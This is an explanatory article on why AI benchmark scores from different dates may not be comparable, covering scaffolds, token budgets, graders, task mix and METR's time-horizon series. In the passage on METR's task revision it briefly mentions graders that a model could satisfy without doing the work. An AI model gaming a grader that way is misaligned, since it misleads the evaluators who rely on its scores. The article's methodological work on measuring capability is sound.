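# Measuring AI Capability Trends with a Fixed Benchmark: What Must Be Held Constant Between Two Dates

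## Why two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. A model's score is its share of successes. Scores of models from successive dates on one benchmark form a capability series, which people read as a trend in what AI can do. This reading assumes that only the model changed between dates. That is often close enough to true for a multiple-choice exam. But many benchmarks now give the model a job that takes many steps and software tools, so the result also depends on the software around the model, the wording of its instructions, the amount of text it may produce and the servers it runs on. All of these tend to change when a new model comes out.

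### One task, from instruction to grade

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a coding task named munge_data. The test-taker gets data files in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and examples of the same kind of data in a second format. They must infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. Skilled humans need about 56 minutes.

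A language model cannot do this by itself. A model is a trained neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Drawing one token after another from those probabilities produces only more text. The network cannot open a file, and it retains nothing from one call to the next except what its input contains. A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, supplies the missing parts. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) counts as harness the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools, and the methods for returning tool output to the model and shortening long conversations. A model and its scaffold together are called an agent.

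A run on munge_data goes roughly like this. The scaffold assembles the prompt, the text the model receives as input, from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the format for calling it, and the task. The model writes a command to list the files. The scaffold extracts the command, executes it on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model looks at the examples, drafts a script, runs it, gets an error message and tries again. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, the scaffold deletes or summarises the older parts. The run ends when the model submits its script or reaches the token budget, a cap on the text it may read and write on one task. A grading program then checks the result and records a success or a failure.

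A model can fail here for reasons that have little to do with its ability to infer conversion rules. The scaffold may not recognise a command written in a slightly different format, or it may leave the one example that mattered out of a summary. One of the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, stops any command after 30 seconds, so it could cut off a correct but slow script before it finishes. The grader gives all of these failures the same score of zero.

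Evaluators work to remove such failures through elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. METR, the research organisation where Kwa and colleagues did their study, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold for it and fix whatever causes spurious failures. They then start the real test, with six independent runs per task.

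Scores also depend on the means of access. Evaluators usually reach a model over the internet, through its developer or another company that hosts it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, sent the same science questions to the same open models at different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Scaffold, prompt, tools, budget, number of attempts, feedback and means of access form the setup, which is everything about a test run except the model and the tasks.

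### The score as a function

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as $B(M, H)$, a joint result of the model $M$ and the harness $H$. Spelling out the other ingredients gives

$$\text{score} = B(M, T, H, P, b, a)$$

where $T$ is the task set, $P$ the prompt, $b$ the token budget and $a$ the means of access. Model output is partly random, so $B$ stands for the average over many runs. Leaderboards usually print the result beside the name of the model and leave out most of the rest.

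Now take two published scores, one for an older model $M_1$ under setup $s_1$ and one for a newer model $M_2$ under setup $s_2$, on identical tasks. Their difference splits into two parts:

$$B(M_2, s_2) - B(M_1, s_1) = [B(M_2, s_2) - B(M_1, s_2)] + [B(M_1, s_2) - B(M_1, s_1)]$$

The first bracket is the difference between two models' scores under one setup, which is the controlled comparison that a reader of a capability series wants. The second bracket is the difference between one model's scores under two setups, and it is guaranteed to be zero only if the setups are the same. If they differ, calculating either bracket requires $B(M_1, s_2)$, the older model's score under the newer setup, and in most cases nobody has run that test.

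Suppose the published scores are 40% for the older model and 60% for the newer one, and someone then fills in the other two cells.

| | Older setup | Newer setup |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 50% |
| Newer model | 45% | 60% |

The published gain is 20 points, but the models differ by 10 points under the newer setup and by 5 under the older one. The setup therefore accounts for at least half of the apparent progress, and the gain due to the model itself depends on which setup is used to measure it. The 5-point difference between the two measurements is the interaction, meaning how much more the change of setup helped one model than the other. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible explanation: a scaffold that makes the model check its own work helps a model prone to false confidence more than a cautious one.

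The size of the second bracket varies a great deal in practice. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone can shift GPT-5's score by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes only 0.3% of the variance in its results to the scaffold.

### Why the setup changes along with the model

None of this would matter much if evaluators picked a setup once and kept it. They have good reasons not to.

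Differences in tool interfaces can make two scores hard to compare. Early language models continued a text, while later ones were trained to issue tool calls in a set format, and a scaffold written for one kind works badly with the other. When METR revised its tasks and testing software together in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of 33 earlier models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The models that were not re-measured only have scores from the old setup, and those scores may never be updated.

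Token budgets grow for a similar reason. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so a budget of millions would have been pointless. Newer models handle far longer contexts and reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that older models answered in a few sentences. If an evaluator kept the old cap, a newer model's score would mostly reflect the cap rather than the model's ability.

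Scores can also differ because of elicitation. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, sometimes a generic one and sometimes the developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex. This makes sense for measuring each model at its best, but it means the scaffold can change along with the model. Developers have a commercial motive to do the same, and the scores they publish at release tend to come from scaffolds they tuned themselves. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that developers' figures for recent Claude and Gemini models were a few points above the best open-source results.

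These differences can raise or lower the newer model's score relative to the older one's, so both the direction and the size of the error have to be measured. Setups generally improve, which should favor the newer model, but in METR's own check, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old testing software than under its replacement. Epoch AI also found that hosting companies were noticeably worse at serving newly released models than established ones, which lowers the newest scores.

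### Time horizons and doubling times

Much of the evidence on AI trends comes in units of time instead of percentages. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled humans on software tasks and then asked how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is one half. To find it they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

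$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes humans time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that best match the agent's recorded successes and failures. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so $p$ is 50%.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta = 0.6$, the formula gives a $1/(1 + e^{0.6})$, or 35%, chance of success on two-hour tasks, which are one doubling beyond the horizon. On half-hour tasks it gives 65%. The chance reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% horizons.

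The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

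Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The endpoints give a rough check. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in about 2,250 days, which works out to one doubling every 193 days. This is below 207 because o3 is above the fitted line.

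In the formula, $h$ describes the whole agent, including its scaffold, but the chart plots it at the model's release date. Suppose a better scaffold raises the 60-minute agent above from 35% to 50% on two-hour tasks and shifts the rest of the curve accordingly. Its horizon would double to two hours, which would look like 207 days of progress even though only the scaffold had changed.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does no harm to the trend, because on a logarithmic scale it moves the whole line up or down and leaves the slope alone. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single horizon for this reason. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports them: a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, yet doubling times moved by less than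 10% in every variant tried. But a setup that improves year by year produces an error that grows with the release date, and this tilts the line. If models alone double the horizon every 207 days and better setups double it every 730 days, the rates add:

$$\frac{1}{207} + \frac{1}{730} \approx \frac{1}{161}$$

The chart would show a doubling time of 161 days.

Doublings in time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and finds that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

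### Who relies on the slope

Forecasters are the most open about relying on METR's series. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical piece in Transformer, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) judged from a fall in the doubling time, from about 210 days historically to about 135 in 2025, that progress had sped up by maybe half. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the series a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Many leading developers have also promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities.

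An error in the slope shifts the forecast dates. Going from a horizon of five hours to one of 167 hours, a working month, takes about five doublings. That is roughly 1,050 days at 207 days per doubling and roughly 815 days at 161, so the drifting setup in the example above would make the forecast date almost eight months too early. A slope that is too shallow would make the date too late, and safeguards timed by it would arrive after the ability they were meant for.

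*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast affected by the second problem. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, one doubling short of the guess with ten months to go. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, with its lower end barely above the longest horizon measured in January, so this one estimate could not show whether the slope was wrong.

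Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from the benchmark overstate what AI can do on real work. Naam's projections of the 80%-success time horizon from METR's series were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks.

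## Deciding what the series should measure

Before the first run, an evaluator measuring a trend has to decide which setup each model will get. Three policies make sense, and they can produce quite different trends from the same models and tasks.

A fixed-setup series gives every model the same scaffold, prompt, tools and budget. It shows how much a user would gain by putting a newer model into an existing system and changing nothing else. A best-available series gives each model the best setup that existed when the model came out, so it shows what people could get AI to do at each date. A common-list series runs every model, old or new, under the same list of setups and keeps each model's highest score. If $S$ is the list, a model's score is

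$$\max_{s \in S} B(M, s)$$

which shows how much each model can do when all of them get the same chances.

### Costs and weaknesses

The fixed-setup series needs one set of runs per model, and outsiders can repeat it. Apart from chance, any difference between two scores comes from the models. But no setup suits all models equally well. In one transcript that Kwa and colleagues published, GPT-3 got the syntax for tool calls wrong even after a reminder of the format. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to use the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues entered a score of zero for it on every task outside the suite of very short ones. An old setup can also hold back a new model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index that tests models under several scaffolds. They speculate that developers may gain by training models inside their own scaffolds.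 A model trained that way could do worse in anyone else's.

For safety work, the best-available series is the natural choice. METR (2024) explains in its elicitation guidelines that users of a widely deployed model will try many ways of getting more out of it, and that a thief can fine-tune a stolen one, so a score from a plain scaffold would understate the risk. But the series reflects progress in setups as well as in models. It also depends on how hard people have searched for a good setup, which varies with the benchmark's popularity. Each model's score stays at its release-date value, even if a scaffold written a year later would have raised it.

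If every model is tested with the same list of setups, older models also benefit from newer scaffolds, and a model that cannot work with one scaffold can still do well in another. However, testing twelve models in four setups takes 48 sets of runs instead of 12. Adding a fifth setup takes another 12, and developers may have already withdrawn some of the models.

Taking the maximum can also inflate a score by chance. Suppose a model is equally good under three setups, and each measured score has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 3 points. The highest of the three will on average be about 2.5 points too high. This does little harm if every model has three tries, but it favors a new model that had three over an old one that had one. An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the setup on one group of tasks and measuring the score on another.

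### Splitting the gain between model and setup

An invented example shows how far apart the series can be. The new setup did not exist when the older model came out.

| | Old setup | New setup | Gain from the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Newer model | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Gain from the model | 10 | 20 | |

A best-available series compares the two published scores, 40 and 75, and shows the naive gain, which is the 35-point difference between them. A fixed-setup series shows a gain of 10 points under the old setup and 20 under the new one. A series that uses a common list of both setups compares 55 with 75 and also shows a gain of 20 points, because the new setup is better for both models.

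To split up the 35 points, start from the older model under the old setup and change one thing at a time. Changing only the model adds 10 points. Changing only the setup adds 15. If the two gains simply added up, the newer model would score 65 under the new setup, but it scores 75. The other 10 points are the interaction:

$$\underbrace{75 - 40}_{35} = \underbrace{(50 - 40)}_{10} + \underbrace{(55 - 40)}_{15} + \underbrace{(75 - 50 - 55 + 40)}_{10}$$

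The interaction is also the difference between the two model gains (20 − 10) and between the two setup gains (25 − 15).

People often want two numbers instead of three. One way to get two is to average the model's gain over both setups, (10 + 20)/2 = 15, and the setup's gain over both models, (15 + 25)/2 = 20. These add up to 35 because averaging assigns half of the interaction to the model and half to the setup. Game theorists call this rule the Shapley value. It extends to more factors, but it needs a score for every combination, which means eight scores if the model, the scaffold and the budget all changed, and sixteen if the prompt did too.

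The 15 points credited to the newer model depend on a convention for dividing a shared gain. The newer model gains 10 points with the old setup, and the new setup adds 15 points to the older model's score. Another 10 points appear only when the newer model and the new setup are used together. No measurement could show whether those points belong to the model or the setup, and more runs would only make the four scores more precise. Splitting them equally gives the model its 15 points, but averaging over a different pair of setups would give a different number.

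The size of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a new setup raises an older model's score from 80 to 90 and a newer model's from 90 to 95. In points, the setup helped the newer model only half as much. In odds of success, it slightly more than doubled both (from 4 to 9, and from 9 to 19), so there is almost no interaction. The example in the table does not have this ambiguity, because the newer model would have scored about 65 whether the new setup had added the same number of points to both models' scores or multiplied their odds by the same factor.

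Models and scaffolds can interact so strongly that the same change of scaffold raises some models' accuracy and lowers others'. Gundlach and colleagues found this on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing and file reading, when they switched from a general scaffold to a specialised one. On ScienceAgentBench, however, a scaffold with a self-debugging step helped every model.

Stronger models are not necessarily less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds and found that the scaffold's effect differed significantly from model to model. On the harder questions, Anthropic's most capable model gained more from elaborate scaffolds than its two smaller models did. However, the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two, so the tools may account for part of these differences.

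### The choice of a base setup

Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation. Suppose a household buys 10 loaves at \$2 in one year and 15 loaves at \$3 in the next, so its spending rises by \$25. The higher price accounts for \$10 of this rise at the old quantity and \$15 at the new one. The \$5 difference is an interaction, the extra dollar paid on each of the five extra loaves. A Laspeyres price index uses the quantities of the base period, and a Paasche index uses those of the current period. The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two, much like the averaged split above. A statistical office picks a base, states it, and keeps it long enough for people to compare the figures, without having to prove that one index is the true one.

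Running every model under the old setup corresponds to a Laspeyres index. A statistics office can publish that index without a new survey of what people buy, and an evaluator can likewise add a new model without re-running the old ones. But scaffolds go out of date, as shopping baskets do. Running every model under the newest setup corresponds to a Paasche index. It suits the newest models better, but the evaluator has to revise the whole history each time the setup changes.

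One difference is that a statistical office can work out what the old basket costs at today's prices by multiplying numbers it already has, whereas an evaluator must run the older model under the new setup while that model is still available.

### Published recommendations

Staff at Epoch AI, giving their own views rather than the organisation's in a newsletter post, recommend different setups for different purposes. For comparing models, they consider a standard scaffold usually good enough and suggest mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source one. For assessing the frontier, they recommend leading products such as Claude Code. They warn against customising the scaffold for each model, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting it until the score goes up is fitting the setup to the test.

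Gundlach and colleagues also make the choice depend on the purpose, but they distinguish different purposes. In their view, a leaderboard meant to predict typical use should fix the scaffold that people will deploy. One meant to find a system's maximum ability should run each model under several scaffolds and take the best result.

There is real disagreement about whether a fixed-setup series should use a standard research scaffold or a deployed one. A research scaffold isolates the model, while results from a deployed one predict how the model will do in a particular product. Both aims are legitimate, but the developer of a deployed scaffold may change it at any time.

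For measuring maximum ability, the two recommendations rest on different assumptions. Using one leading product makes sense if that product is the best setup. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with those from METR's own general scaffolds. Neither product was clearly better than the scaffolds. In repeated resampling of the results to estimate uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that developers build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report to a user, although no user was present, and sometimes offered to commit the changes.

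Yet on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. If the best scaffold changes with the benchmark, an evaluator who wants maximum performance has to try several. Others would rather plot performance against spending than report one number, and Tom Cunningham surveyed such metrics in METR's *Notes* in July 2026.

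### METR's development set

METR's series is somewhere between best-available and common-list. Choosing each model's scaffold on a development set of practice tasks, then scoring the model with that scaffold on a separate test set, removes the bias from picking the luckiest result.

Under the 2024 guidelines, the evaluator reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the failures by cause. Some failures are spurious, which means they are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. Trade-offs fall in between. They are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, like checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. The evaluator keeps improving the setup until they have removed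 all spurious failures and seriously tried to fix the main causes of the rest, or at least the top five. On the test set, the evaluator corrects only spurious failures and any type they had already decided to patch. METR called this advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used it in a full evaluation.

Stopping when the spurious failures are gone is a better way to equalise elicitation than spending equal hours on each model, because it aims to bring every model equally close to its best. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. o1 struggled to use tools and to react to their output, so equal hours might well have left it with more spurious failures than the rest.

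The failure counts in the paper suggest that METR did not quite get both models equally close to their best performance. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 abandoned the task early or submitted unchecked work in 8 of its failed runs, and o1 did so in 16. METR's guidelines treat much of this behaviour as spurious, so o1 may have been further below its best than GPT-4 was. But o1's failures came from harder tasks, on which giving up may reflect a lack of ability.

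Unequal elicitation matters more for the trend than for any single score. Kwa and colleagues regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do, but a series of lower bounds does not give a lower bound on the slope. If two models released two years apart have measured horizons of 10 and 80 minutes, the measured horizon has doubled three times, or once every 243 days. The doubling time would be 365 days if better elicitation doubled only the older model's horizon, and 183 days if it doubled only the newer model's.

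METR's setup has changed over time. Ten of the twelve models in the paper's list of scaffolds ran in Modular, a simple loop in which the model issues one command at a time. o1 ran in Triframe, which makes the model propose six commands, score each twice and execute the one with the highest score. METR later ran GPT-5 in Triframe with a budget of 16 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, another simple loop, with a budget of 8 million.

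A comparison can be fair even when the models use different scaffolds. In preliminary runs, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so putting both in one scaffold would have penalised one of them. In the invented example, if the new setup had lowered the older model's score from 40 to 30, the older model would have kept its 40 under a common list, and the gain would have been 35, the same as the naive gain. Choosing a scaffold for each model gives the same result as a common list, provided that the older models had the same choice.

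For its change of testing software in January 2026, from Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, METR has published all four cells of the two-by-two table. These are the 50% time horizons of the oldest and the newest of the five models in its check, on the same tasks, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Opus 4.5's time horizon is 31 times GPT-4o's when both are measured under Vivaria and 45 times when both are measured under Inspect, or 5.0 and 5.5 doublings. The models came out about 560 days apart, so the doubling time is 113 days under Vivaria and 102 days under Inspect. The half-doubling difference between the two programs may be mostly noise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about 21 hours under both, and the two programs gave almost the same horizons when METR ran three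 models on its enlarged task suite.

The evidence for 2025 models therefore points to little drift, but the earlier part of the series is less certain. It would help to follow METR's guidelines, which recommend running the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 to see whether the score is as expected. Repeating this with every change of setup would also fill in the older model's missing cell, but only while that model is still available. OpenAI has withdrawn an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, so METR's results for them on its new tasks come only from the old software.

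### Publishing a low and a high series

An evaluator can also publish two series, one with low elicitation and one with high, and let readers see the gap. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. Its low-elicitation series covers 17 models run on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation series adds scores from public leaderboards, where nearly every entry used a different scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

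They then extended both series by using a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers, from its release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the forecast was 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. The high series was forecast to reach 90% around March 2026 and the low one in January 2028, so the choice of series alone moved the forecast by 22 months. On Cybench, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was smaller because far fewer people had tried to get good scores on Cybench. Any best-available series has this weakness, since it depends on how much effort people have put into the benchmark.

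Their scores date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer models soon passed them. By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the best result on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, according to a forum comment by tdko in *tdko's Shortform*. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not hold for later models either. A year later, METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, but Starace measured a gap of up to 28 points between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. Anyone who publishes both series has to remeasure the gap between them for each new model and benchmark.

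## Keeping the tasks and the grading the same

A comparison between two models is controlled only if both take the same test. Six things have to match: the items, their wording, the environment the model works in, the graders, the weights that combine individual results into one score, and the code that calculates it. Maintainers revise all six, usually for good reasons and usually without renaming the benchmark, so a shared name does not guarantee the same test.

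### What changes under one name

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a reported bug in an open-source Python project. The model gets the code and the report, and writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1. According to a footnote, OpenAI left out 23 problems whose solutions could not run on its infrastructure, so the score is a share of the other 477. Counting the 23 as failures would lower it to 52.1%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 56.7%.

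OpenAI reported scores for both GPT-5 and o3 on these 477 problems, so its comparison of the two, 74.9% against 69.1%, is sound in this respect. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because the problem sets differ. Epoch AI uses 484 problems, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. On the full 500, GPT-5 would score between 71.5% and 76.1%, so a rival with 73% on the full set could be ahead of it or behind.

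The true effect is probably smaller than these limits. Epoch AI calculated that its 16 exclusions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other problem and none of those. But runs on the official leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once, and excluding all 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score there from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's list is longer, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of its exclusions.

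The wording can differ even when the items are identical. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because a model that renames a function while tidying up would fail even with a correct fix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, that differ slightly from earlier figures. A footnote attributes the difference to OpenAI having run the earlier tests on a previous version of the exam.

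The environment can make the same problem easier or harder. Epoch AI blocks network access during SWE-bench runs and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the bug report, because it contains the human fix and leaving it in would make the test easier. In tau-bench, which simulates customer service, a second language model plays the customer. Replacing that model also changes the test, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of model can have a sizable effect on the score.

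Changes of grader have produced some of the largest documented shifts. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of what a user said earlier in a conversation, and a language model does the grading. OpenAI found that the default grader, GPT-4o, often mis-scored answers, and that o3-mini was more accurate. Its GPT-4.1 announcement gives scores from both graders, in per cent:

| Model tested | GPT-4o as grader | o3-mini as grader | Change |
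|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 39.9 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0 | 31.1 | +16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3 | 25.6 | +5.3 |

With the better grader, GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 10.5 points to 6.3, and the two small models swap places. In August 2025 OpenAI announced 69.6% for GPT-5, using o3-mini as the grader. That is 31.3 points above GPT-4.1's headline score of 38.3%, but the gain is 23.4 points when o3-mini grades both models.

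Even on a multiple-choice exam, the method of extracting answers can change the scores. Evaluators of GPQA-Diamond often use a fixed text pattern to find the letter of the model's answer. When OpenAI used a language model to find it instead, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54%, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than a point. This cut GPT-4.1's lead from about 20 points to about 12. Presumably GPT-4o more often wrote its answer in a form that the pattern missed.

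Graders that run code also make mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found some tests so narrow that they rejected working fixes, and others that checked for functionality the problem description never mentioned.

### The mix of easy and hard tasks

A change in the proportions of easy and hard tasks can make a better model look worse, even if the grading is perfect. Suppose model A solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a newer model B solves 95% and 30%. The benchmark starts with 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, but its maintainers later change it to 30 easy and 70 hard because it has become too easy. Model A would score 58% on the original benchmark, and model B would score 49.5% on the revised one.

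| | Old mix (60 easy, 40 hard) | New mix (30 easy, 70 hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 34 |
| Model B | 69 | 49.5 |

B beats A by 11 points on the old mix and by 15.5 on the new one. But if A's published score is from the old version and B's is from the new one, the scores fall from 58 to 49.5, and B appears 8.5 points worse even though it is better at both kinds of task. This happens because switching to the new mix lowers A's score by 24 points, which is more than B's 15.5-point lead on that mix.

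The change in task mix is easy to correct for if the evaluator publishes results by difficulty. Applying the old proportions to B's success rates gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69, which is comparable with A's 58. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in a young country and an old one, applying both countries' rates at each age to one age structure. The method assumes that the new hard tasks are about as hard as the old ones, which an evaluator can check only by running the same model on both.

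OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) provides the necessary groups for that benchmark, classing 196 of the 500 problems as taking under 15 minutes to fix and 45 as taking over an hour. Leaving out 23 problems would hardly change the mix of difficulty if they were spread evenly, but it would change the mix if most of them came from the 45 that take over an hour.

Changing the tasks' weights changes the benchmark's mix even if the tasks stay the same. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own. Fithian compares this with two other reasonable schemes. The family of 16 would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same as the single task if all families had equal weight. The choice matters little for METR, since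 dropping the square-root rule changes its horizons by less than 10%.

### From Time Horizon 1 to 1.1

METR's January 2026 revision shows how changing the tasks can affect a real trend. METR replaced its original series, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The new tasks came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks after TH1 came out. The removed or updated tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or graders that a model could easily satisfy without doing the work.

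Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time, and 13 got both. In the new suite, 102 tasks (45%) are unchanged.

The revision made the measurements of strong models more precise. TH1 had 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and TH1.1 has 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimated times for the rest.

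METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Its announcement gives both horizons for seven of them, in minutes with 95% intervals:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
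| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The estimates for the old models fell and those for the recent ones rose, which makes the trend steeper. Six of the seven new estimates are inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. Its horizon was 57% longer than the March version's in TH1, but the two are almost equal in TH1.1, so the revision removed almost all of the apparent progress between them.

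For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). The doubling time is therefore 21% shorter, and the rate of progress, which is its inverse, is 26% higher (165/131 = 1.26). METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, but that figure is approximately the reduction in doubling time. Over a year, the horizon grows 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

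The two trend lines also use different sets of models, because METR re-estimated fewer than half of them, but the missing models probably explain little of the change in doubling time. A line fitted to just the seven models in the table, using their release dates, has a doubling time of about 174 days under TH1 and 138 days under TH1.1, which is again 21% shorter.

METR notes that the new doubling time of 131 days is within the old confidence interval, though only just above the lower limit of 129. It warns that this is not very reassuring, because the interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. METR attributes the change in doubling time to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

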